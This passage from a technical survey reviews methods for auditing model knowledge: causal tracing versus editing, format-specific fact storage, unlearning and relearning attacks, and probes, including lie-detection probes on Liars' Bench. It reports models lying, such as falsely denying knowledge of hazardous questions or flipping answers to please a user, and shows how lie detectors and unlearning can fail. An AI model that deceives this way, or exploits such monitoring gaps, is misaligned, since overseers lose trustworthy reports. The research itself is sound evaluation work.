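Facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit at layer 6, as they should be if an edit has to reach the place where the fact is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet ROME could change them by editing layer 6.

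ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored reworded prompts and similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or a second dataset. They also tried three other editing methods and other goals, including erasing the fact instead of replacing it. In these variants, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance.

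Causal tracing can still be right, since it finds where activations carry information about the answer during a run, while editing finds where changing the weights can alter the answer. These places can differ because every layer adds to the same running total, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contributed. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An auditor who edits layer 6 and gets "Paris" has therefore learned that layer 6 can control the answer, but the old fact may have been stored elsewhere. The study used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

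Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same weakness in a different setting. Earlier work had used a probe to pick out 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where it represents truthfulness. Steering these heads with that work's simple method worked much better than steering random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible intervention for each set of heads. The 16 chosen heads now made the model about as truthful as training the whole model did, and so did 16 random heads. Five of 24 randomly picked heads worked equally well on their own. Truthfulness is a tendency rather than a stored fact, but in both cases a successful edit is evidence of location only if equally well-optimized edits fail elsewhere.

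### One fact in six question formats

The editing studies mostly asked models to complete sentences. Elhelo and colleagues tested whether models use the same weights to recall a fact in other formats. They took 46 facts for each of five relations, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument, and asked about each fact in six ways: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, picking the right answer out of four, picking the wrong answer out of two, and judging a statement true or false.

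The first experiment followed these facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Let $E(f,t)$ be the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives fact $f$ in format $t$, $E(f,\bar{t})$ the first at which it does so in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the point at which it masters format $t$. With a single store, the model should have the fact in format $t$ as soon as it has the fact in another format and has mastered $t$:

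$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\ E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

Elhelo and colleagues counted a fact as reliable when the average probability of the right answer, corrected for guessing, exceeded 0.6. They counted a format as mastered when the model reliably gave at least 25% of the facts in it. They could test the prediction on 1,031 of the 1,380 fact-format pairs. It failed for about half of them, as it did in the 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's failure rate was similar at stricter and looser thresholds, but the larger model's rate fell to 33.5% at the strictest threshold.

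The second experiment looked for the weights involved in finished models. For each fact and format, the researchers trained a mask, which marks a small set of neurons and attention heads. Training minimized the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

The four terms set these targets:

- Necessity ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}}$): with the marked components switched off, the probability of the right answer should fall to chance, which is 0 for open questions and 0.25 for four options. The loss is the squared distance from that level.
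- Sufficiency ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}}$): when placeholders replace the subject's name, patching in the marked components' activations from the intact question should restore the original probability.
- Specificity ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}}$): neither intervention should affect other facts in the same format or the same fact in other formats.
- Sparsity ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$): the mask should mark as few components as possible, with $\beta$ setting the weight of this term.

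The researchers then tested the masks on wordings not used in training. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a mask's components mainly harmed its own target, and patching them in recovered 69–102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholders. In Gemma-2-27B, the largest model in this experiment, switching them off cut accuracy on the target by 10–93% and changed it by at most 2% elsewhere. Training had forced the masks for one fact to share no components. When the researchers removed this rule, masks for different formats still shared only about 5% of their neurons.

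A third experiment compared immediate answers with answers after written reasoning. When Gemma-2-9B was asked which country a landmark is in, switching off a format's own components reduced accuracy by 20–72% for immediate answers but only by 12–30% for answers after reasoning. The researchers then switched off the components of whichever other format did the most damage. This reduced accuracy by at most 8% for immediate answers and by 11–31% for answers after reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to draw on the components of several formats, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. An auditor who cannot get a fact with a direct question may still get it by having the model write out its reasoning first.

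### Could there still be a single store?

Someone who believes in a single store could reply that some facts are stored only weakly, and that recognizing an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. The timing data partly support this. When the model first had a fact in a format that only requires choosing or judging an answer, the fact appeared on time in the other formats in 3–42% of cases, excluding true-or-false statements. For facts the model could already produce, this happened in 40–90% of cases. The criterion for mastery is also low, since a model can meet it for a format and still fail on most of the facts in that format.

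Elhelo and colleagues tested a simple version of this reply with an analysis of variance that gave each fact its own strength and each format its own difficulty. If only these two factors mattered, the remaining variance would be noise. Instead, the particular combination of fact and format explained 23% of the variance in the final model. This is evidence against the simplest version of a single store, but the analysis assumes that strength and difficulty add up on a logarithmic scale. A shared store could produce the same pattern if extra strength helped some formats more than others.

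Another possible reply is that the formats share one store but each has its own machinery for reading it. Damage to the machinery should then affect every fact in that format, and damage to the store should affect the fact in every format, but the masks had neither effect. The remaining possibility is that the machinery is specific to one fact in one format. Elhelo and colleagues argue that such machinery would already encode which fact it reads, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the distinction between storing and reading.

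The distinction may still matter to an auditor. A component could respond to France in a multiple-choice question and pass on a capital that the model retrieved elsewhere. Removing that component would block one way the model produces "Paris" but leave the fact in the weights. The sufficiency test can't rule this out, because the patched activations include what earlier layers computed.

It is also possible that the search would have found such sets of components however the model stores facts. The training directly rewarded specificity, and Wang and Veitch's results show how much a well-trained intervention can do from an arbitrary location. Testing on new wordings shows that the masks did not merely fit particular sentences, but it does not show that models divide their knowledge by format. The same search might also find separate components for two groups of open questions, which would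 suggest that the model holds several interchangeable copies of a fact. Elhelo and colleagues suggest testing this by searching repeatedly within one format, but leave it to future work.

The study therefore makes the idea that each fact is stored in a single place less plausible, but does not rule it out. It shows that removing the components a model needs for a fact in one format can leave the fact available in others, at least for well-known facts that the model gets right in every format.

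### How unlearning works

Developers have the same difficulty when they try to erase knowledge. Unlearning is further training meant to remove certain knowledge from a finished model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, without training a new model from scratch. The developer supplies a forget set of texts about the unwanted knowledge and a retain set of texts about everything else. In the method called gradient difference, training minimizes

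$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Both terms on the right are ordinary prediction errors, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set and stays good at predicting the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) has a similar aim but limits how far training can push the model, which makes it more stable. Rejection tuning trains the model to answer "I don't know". Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's activations in a random direction when the text is about the unwanted subject and otherwise keeps them near their original values.

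None of these methods requires knowing where the model stores the knowledge. Training succeeds once the model stops giving the answer or its activations change, and blocking retrieval can be enough for that.

### Erased facts in another format

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested this with facts about 200 famous people, such as the year of Stephen King's birth. Rejection tuning on questions and answers lowered the probability of the right answer by 58% for similar questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% for multiple choice. Methods trained on running text did better, but their effect also shrank on multiple choice. Gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without the retain term, lowered the probability by 49% for fill-in-the-blank sentences and 20% for multiple choice. Training reduced the model's probability of writing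 "1947" more than its probability of writing "A" when "1947" was option A.

Ye and colleagues propose a rank-one edit that makes a model treat one subject as another. For example, the edited model processes "Stephen King" as if it were "Donald Trump", so it answers with facts about Trump in every format they tested. This may be a good way to prevent ordinary users from getting facts about King, but it is doubtful that the edit erases them, because it changes how the model recognizes the name and does not target the facts themselves.

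Other studies also found that unlearning depends on how a question is worded. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that simply rewording a question, or placing five examples before it, could raise accuracy on supposedly erased knowledge more than tenfold. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models made many errors on the questions used in unlearning but far fewer on differently phrased questions about the same claims. Unlearning was again less effective on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions than on true-or-false statements.

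### Erased facts after retraining on other facts

Rewording can show that a fact is still present, but an auditor can never try every wording. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed a more thorough test. They first defined removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those the process would have produced had the answer been 1949. Formally, with $Y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning process,

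$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack:

1. They collected facts that do not help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century.
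2. They applied unlearning to all of them.
3. They retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts, 628 in total.
4. They tested it on the remaining 157, which the retraining had not mentioned.

If the model now answers the remaining questions, the retraining can't have taught it the answers. It must have undone a general tendency to withhold them. For knowledge from the original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, as long as the unlearning had not seriously damaged the model's other abilities. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other knowledge to 25%, retraining recovered much of the erased knowledge.

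The exception was a set of made-up birthdays that the researchers had first added by fine-tuning. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers kept recovery of those birthdays below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to remove. If so, tests that teach a model invented facts and then erase them make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

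Many later studies retrain on the erased material itself, which is easier to arrange but makes the results harder to interpret. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applied NPO to a 7-billion-parameter model using the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Accuracy after unlearning was 26%, about chance level for four options. Three rounds of retraining on samples from the forget set raised it to 51%, but some of that gain may be new learning.

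Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, dealt with this problem by including a model that had never had the knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until their outputs nearly matched in both languages, so an auditor who could only query the two models could hardly have told them apart. When they later trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, because its weights still held something about Korean that did not show in its outputs.

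### Methods that hold up better

In the same study, Lee and colleagues trained a third model from random weights to copy the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This suggested a remedy, which is to suppress the knowledge with ordinary unlearning and then train a fresh model on the suppressed model's outputs. The fresh model picks up the behavior without inheriting the old weights. To save computation, the researchers also tried damaging the old weights partway:

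$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales it, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. Higher values of $\alpha$ made the model more resistant to relearning but required more training to repair it. At the strongest setting, the model was as resistant as one trained from scratch on filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% of the computation. The method also slowed relearning of WMDP knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, but general knowledge scores fell by almost 5%, and other methods gave a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general knowledge.

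Researchers can also choose where knowledge will go before the model learns it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some neurons and attention heads for biology while training a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Articles labeled as biology could change only the reserved weights, and the model learned from other labeled text with those weights switched off. Unlabeled text could change all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology then took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same amount needed by a model that had never seen articles on biology or neighboring subjects. After RMU, it took only 13 million. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% slower.

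There is good evidence for where the knowledge is stored in this case, because the researchers controlled where training could store it and compared the result with a model trained without it. However, they tested only a small model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses the same family of methods on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but to remove behaviors learned in later training. Moving knowledge a model already has is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous biology knowledge into removable parts of an existing model, but the remaining weights still scored 64.3% on that subject.

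Several studies from 2026 improve unlearning without starting from new weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets the less prominent directions in the activations and reports that models regain less accuracy after retraining. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the total change to the weights predicts robustness poorly, and that it matters more whether the changes fall on weights used only for the unwanted knowledge. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports that its method prevents the recovery seen with NPO. These results are encouraging, but the reliability of such claims depends on how hard the researchers tried to break the method. Deeb and Roger tested an earlier technique designed to resist fine-tuning, and after trying many training settings they recovered as much accuracy as they got from fine-tuning the original model.

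### What an erasure proves

If an erased fact returns after retraining that could not have taught it, the weights still contained it. An auditor needs to be able to fine-tune the model to test this, but doesn't need the original model or its training data. The auditor also has to check that the erased fact can't be inferred from the facts used in retraining. Deeb and Roger checked this by taking a model that had never seen their invented birthdays and training it on some of them. It scored only 31.2% on the rest. If the retraining includes the erased fact itself, the fact's return is weak evidence that the weights still contained it, unless the model relearns it faster than a comparable model that was never trained on it.

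If the fact does not return, it may be gone or the attack may have been too weak. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so recovering some facts would not help recover the others. The best available evidence of removal is that the model relearns the knowledge as slowly as one trained without it, under every attack the auditor can run.

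A successful erasure is also weak evidence of where the fact was stored. If deleting some weights removes the answer, the answer depended on those weights in the formats tested, but they may only have helped the model retrieve a fact stored elsewhere. The model's failure to answer after the erasure does not show that it ever knew the fact, because a model that never learned it would also fail. To show that the model knew the fact, the auditor needs its answers from before the erasure or a successful recovery of the fact afterwards.

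## Probes: testing whether a known answer is present in the activations

Unlike editing and retraining, a probe leaves the model unchanged. The auditor records the model's activations while it processes a text, then trains a small classifier to predict something from them, such as whether a landmark is in Egypt. If the classifier is right about landmarks that were not in its training examples, the activations contain information about where those landmarks are. This requires white-box access and examples with known answers. A probe can find only what the auditor has labeled, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels.

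### How a linear probe works

Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each entry of the activation vector by a weight and add up the results. Building one takes three steps:

1. The auditor runs the model on labeled examples, such as the names of landmarks inside and outside Egypt, and saves the activations at one layer and token position.
2. The auditor uses some of the examples to fit a direction $w$ in the space of activations.
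3. The auditor scores the remaining examples with $w$ and compares the scores with the labels.

There are two common ways to fit the direction. A logistic probe turns an activation vector $a$ into a probability:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probe gives the correct labels of the training examples as high a probability as possible. A difference-of-means probe is simpler. It subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other:

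$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The score of a new example is then $w^\top a$, or the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $a$. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used the cosine for probes that predict a model's answer before it writes its reasoning.

Suppose that activations have only two entries. In this invented example, the training landmarks in Egypt have the activations $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 3)$, and those elsewhere have $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$. The averages are $(3, 2)$ and $(1, 3)$, so $w = (2, -1)$. The point halfway between the averages has the score 1.5. If the auditor subtracts this from every score, a positive result means "in Egypt". The probe gets all four training examples right, but does worse on new ones:

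| Held-out landmark | Activation | In Egypt? | $w^\top a - 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharga Oasis | $(3, 3)$ | yes | 1.5 |
| Aswan High Dam | $(2, 3)$ | yes | −0.5 |
| Machu Picchu | $(1, 2)$ | no | −1.5 |
| Pyramids of Meroë | $(2, 2)$ | no | 0.5 |

Two of the four predictions are right, which is no better than guessing. But the scores still contain some information, because the Egyptian landmark has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a landmark in Egypt and one elsewhere. This share, 0.75, is called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Most studies of probes report the AUROC because it doesn't depend on the threshold, but a probe with a high AUROC can still give wrong answers if its threshold is badly placed.

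### Control tasks and selectivity

A high score does not by itself show that the model has learned anything about the subject, because the probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. They proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task, which has random labels. The model can't have encoded these labels, so whatever the probe achieves on them is its own doing. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

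$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model. In the real task, the probe uses a word's activations to predict which of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, fits the word in its sentence. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared. If they drew "plural noun" for "the", then "the" had that tag in every sentence. A probe can learn the control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

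| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 97.3% accuracy of the probe with 1,000 hidden units, the highest of any probe, is weak evidence about ELMo because the same probe learned meaningless labels almost as well. It could have reached much of that accuracy by memorizing each word's usual tag. The linear probe is nearly as accurate and much worse at memorizing, so its accuracy is better evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

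*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is too simple. In real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is to memorize each word's tag. The control therefore measures how well a probe memorizes words and may miss other shortcuts.

Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching an activation from written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. Patching worked more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes'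 AUROC was higher than the control probes' by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes were detecting more than position.

### When the text gives the answer away

Random labels don't help if the wording of the input already reveals the real ones. The spelling of "Karnak" may be enough to suggest Egypt to a classifier that has never seen the model's activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring this with a floor, the score a classifier reaches from simple features of the text such as short strings of letters. The ceiling is the best possible score given the full input. The useful number is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

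$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg recalculated the results of several well-known studies in this way. One had reported that Llama-2 represents the locations of places around the world. Letter patterns in the names alone explained 61% of the variance in the coordinates, but the probes explained 63–77% of the remaining variance, so the claim largely holds. Another study had reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chatbot's activations with an accuracy of 0.94–0.98. A classifier given only the conversation reached 0.92–0.98. Those conversations were role-played to reveal the attributes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents them.

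An untrained model gives another useful baseline. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) trained probes to tell contrasting texts apart. On an untrained model, their median accuracy was 0.65 in the residual stream and 0.80 in the hidden units. On every trained checkpoint, it was at least 0.998, too close to the maximum to show whether the model improved with further training.

### Present, used and stated

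Even with good controls, a probe supports only a limited claim. That a piece of information is present in the activations is different from saying that the model uses it or would state it, and each claim needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe predicts it on held-out examples | Random labels, and a classifier that sees only the text |
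| The model uses it | Changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the answer | Random directions of the same length |
| The model would state it | The model gives the answer when asked | Other wordings and formats, and repeated samples |

In the question about the Kharga Oasis, a probe might find Egypt in the activations even though the model didn't use it and reached Cairo through a direct link from the oasis. Or the model might use Egypt to reach Cairo but refuse to name the country because its developer trained it to avoid the subject. If the prompt includes a document about the oasis, the probe may be detecting information from that document, so an auditor testing parametric knowledge has to leave the document out.

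### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much more a model knows by the standard of a probe than by the standard of its outputs. They count a model as knowing a fact to the extent that it ranks right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and let $S$ be some method of scoring answers with the model. Then

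$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big]$$

$K$ is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. It can be computed from external scores, which are based on the model's outputs, or from internal scores, which are based on its activations. The researchers used three external scores: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a logistic probe on the activations for the question and answer together. If the internal score gives a higher $K$ than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

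One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B was far more likely to generate "BMW" than either right answer, and the generation probabilities ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. The probability of "True" ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

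The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model grade them for correctness, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer. In all three models and for all four kinds of fact, the probe gave a higher $K$ than the best external score. The relative gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

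For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. An auditor who relies on repeated sampling would conclude that the model does not know these facts.

The practical gain was smaller. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer. The study used models with 7–9 billion parameters and a single wording of each question. The comparison also favors the probe somewhat, since it learned from about 2,000 labeled questions and the external scores involved no training.

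### How much of the gap needs internal access

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that much of what looks like hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe tested on new logical structures reached an AUROC of 0.964.

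The researchers then subtracted the model's own score for "NO" from its score for "YES". Without any training, this difference ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. It was positive in every case, so the model always answered "YES". Moving the threshold raised accuracy to 81.0%, and placing four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008. In this task, an auditor with access to output probabilities could therefore find most of what a probe finds.

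The probe's own figure also needs some discounting, because a probe still reached 0.817 with the premises removed, when there was nothing for a conclusion to follow from. It was presumably detecting that some of the altered conclusions were implausible in themselves. The evidence is better for invalid conclusions that used the same words with the roles swapped, where the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

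A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings of answers to the same question. But Villuri and colleagues also tested models that wrote their own conclusions, and found that ten visible features of the text, including its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. They note that earlier work had not ruled out such features as an explanation for probes' success. The short names in *Inside-Out* leave fewer of these clues than whole sentences do, so this objection is probably weaker there.

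Other work supports the idea that models store more than they readily recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts tested but fail to recall 26–34% of them directly. With reasoning switched on, they fail to recall 11–12%. This evidence comes from the models' answers, because outsiders have no access to their activations. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helps even with simple questions that have no steps to work through, because the extra tokens allow more computation regardless of their content and because writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve.

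### Readable features that steering does not affect

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared what a probe can read with what changes the answer at different points in training. The study used six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight checkpoints between step 1,000 and step 143,000. It covered four kinds of task, such as ignoring distracting cues or overriding a habitual answer, for a total of 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task.

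For each combination, Xun trained a logistic probe to predict the target from the residual stream. The next step was to steer the model at the same place along the probe's direction, scaled to length one. The outcome was the change $e$ in the lead that the right answer had over the next most likely token. Xun compared it with the effect of random directions of the same length:

$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

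The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 on. The models' outputs took much longer to reflect the same information. For the largest model, the AUROC of the output scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Steering rarely worked. Of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, 43 had a $z$ between −2 and 2. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering toward the right answer made it less likely. The only clear success was the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000. About two of 48 results would fall outside the −2 to 2 range by chance, so a single success is weak evidence.

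Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The data support the first half of this claim better than the second, because the study did not observe the features becoming causal. Steering still had no clear effect at the end of training. Tests of two preregistered hypotheses about how the timing depends on model size and training were inconclusive. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction. The measurement was also too coarse to detect small effects in large models. The largest steering effect anywhere was 0.016, below the noise level of about 0.03 for the two largest models.

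*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different method. Over the training of Pythia-1.4B, probes became steadily better at reading a pairing given in the prompt. However, the study detected no trend toward closer alignment between the directions that encode the pairing and the directions in which small changes to the activations most affect the output.

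Steering can also fail because of how it was done, even when the model uses the direction. Xun changed the activations at a single site. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering along a probe's direction at one layer had an effect that disappeared a few layers later, but steering at a range of layers changed the output. Cox and colleagues steered finished Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models at one layer, but added their probe's direction at every token after the prompt. This flipped the models' answers more often than adding perpendicular directions of the same length. Some directions found by probes therefore influence answers, but an auditor has to test each one, and should try several ways of steering before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

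### Truth probes on new topics

If models had one direction for truth, an auditor could train a probe on simple statements and use it to check answers on any subject. There is some evidence for such a direction. Garg reanalyzed truth probes that earlier researchers had trained on statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven". Within that set the wording gives the answer away, and the text classifier scored 0.97–0.99. On Spanish–English translations the same classifier fell to 0.49, while the probes reached 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, this gives

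$$U = \frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.94$$

The probes must have found something that statements about numbers and translations have in common.

But this does not extend to every kind of falsehood. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and worked well on the others. But they all scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They scored about the same when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the instruction.

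A probe trained on all these cases together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that there are both a general truth direction and directions that work only for particular subjects, and that training on one kind of example doesn't find the general one. The general direction was worse for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while adding most of the specific directions slightly increased that preference. So the direction most useful for monitoring a model may have little to do with how the model produces answers.

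### Detecting lies

A lie is a statement that the model itself represents as false, so a truth probe that flags an honest mistake has not detected a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested lie detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by four open models. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on the dataset used to build them and 0.732 on the others. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar drop, from as high as 1.000 to at most 0.722 on two new datasets combined.

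That average combines two very different scores, since the best probe reached 0.992 on one of the new datasets and 0.706 on the other. In the easier one, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the instructions before them differed. The probe may therefore have learned to detect an instruction to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, also found that the choice of instructions used to train a probe explained 70.6% of the variation in its performance. They recommend matching the probe to a specific kind of deception instead of looking for a universal lie detector.

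In one Liars' Bench dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does know. Nearly all the lies are denials, so a detector that flags every "I do not know" would score 0.916 without looking at the activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only identically worded replies, which for Llama were 78 lies and 112 honest denials.

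For this comparison they built a difference-of-means probe without using any lies. They took 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and set the model's reply to every question to the same denial. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave a direction for knowing the answer. This direction separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, while the top 2.5% of random directions scored at least 0.733 and 0.755 respectively. The result was barely above the random range on Qwen and inside it on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. Even the Llama and Mistral results don't prove that the probe detects knowledge, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions and the probe may respond to that difference.

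A probe can also rank lies well but fail as a detector. An ordinary probe on Llama scored 0.936 at ranking the lies in this dataset, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies. The researchers also set a separate threshold for each dataset, so that each detector flagged 1% of the honest answers in it. Among the six detectors they compared this way, the highest share of lies caught on any model was 47%.

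### Moving a probe to another model

An auditor can't apply a probe trained on one model directly to another, because the activations may differ in length and their entries don't correspond. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) addresses this by describing activations in relation to a common set of anchor examples. With this method, probes that predict whether a solution to a math problem will be correct scored 78.0 out of 100 on new models, 3.8 points less than probes of the same kind trained on the model itself. In another test, every probe transferred from a different model was close to chance on Llama 3.2 3B, although a probe trained on that model worked well. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models from four families using only unlabeled text, and found that simple probes based on differences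 between averages transferred best.

A probe may work only at the token position where it was trained, even within one model. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes at a token added to the end of a statement for judging it true or false, then tested them at the end of the text without that token. The best AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.70 on Gemma 2 2B. The best result on Llama 3.2 3B was 0.56, and no probe did significantly better than chance on Qwen 2.5 3B. A low score from a transferred probe is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the information. An auditor would need at least labeled examples from the same model and a probe trained at the position being tested to conclude that.

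## Reading stored content without knowing what to ask

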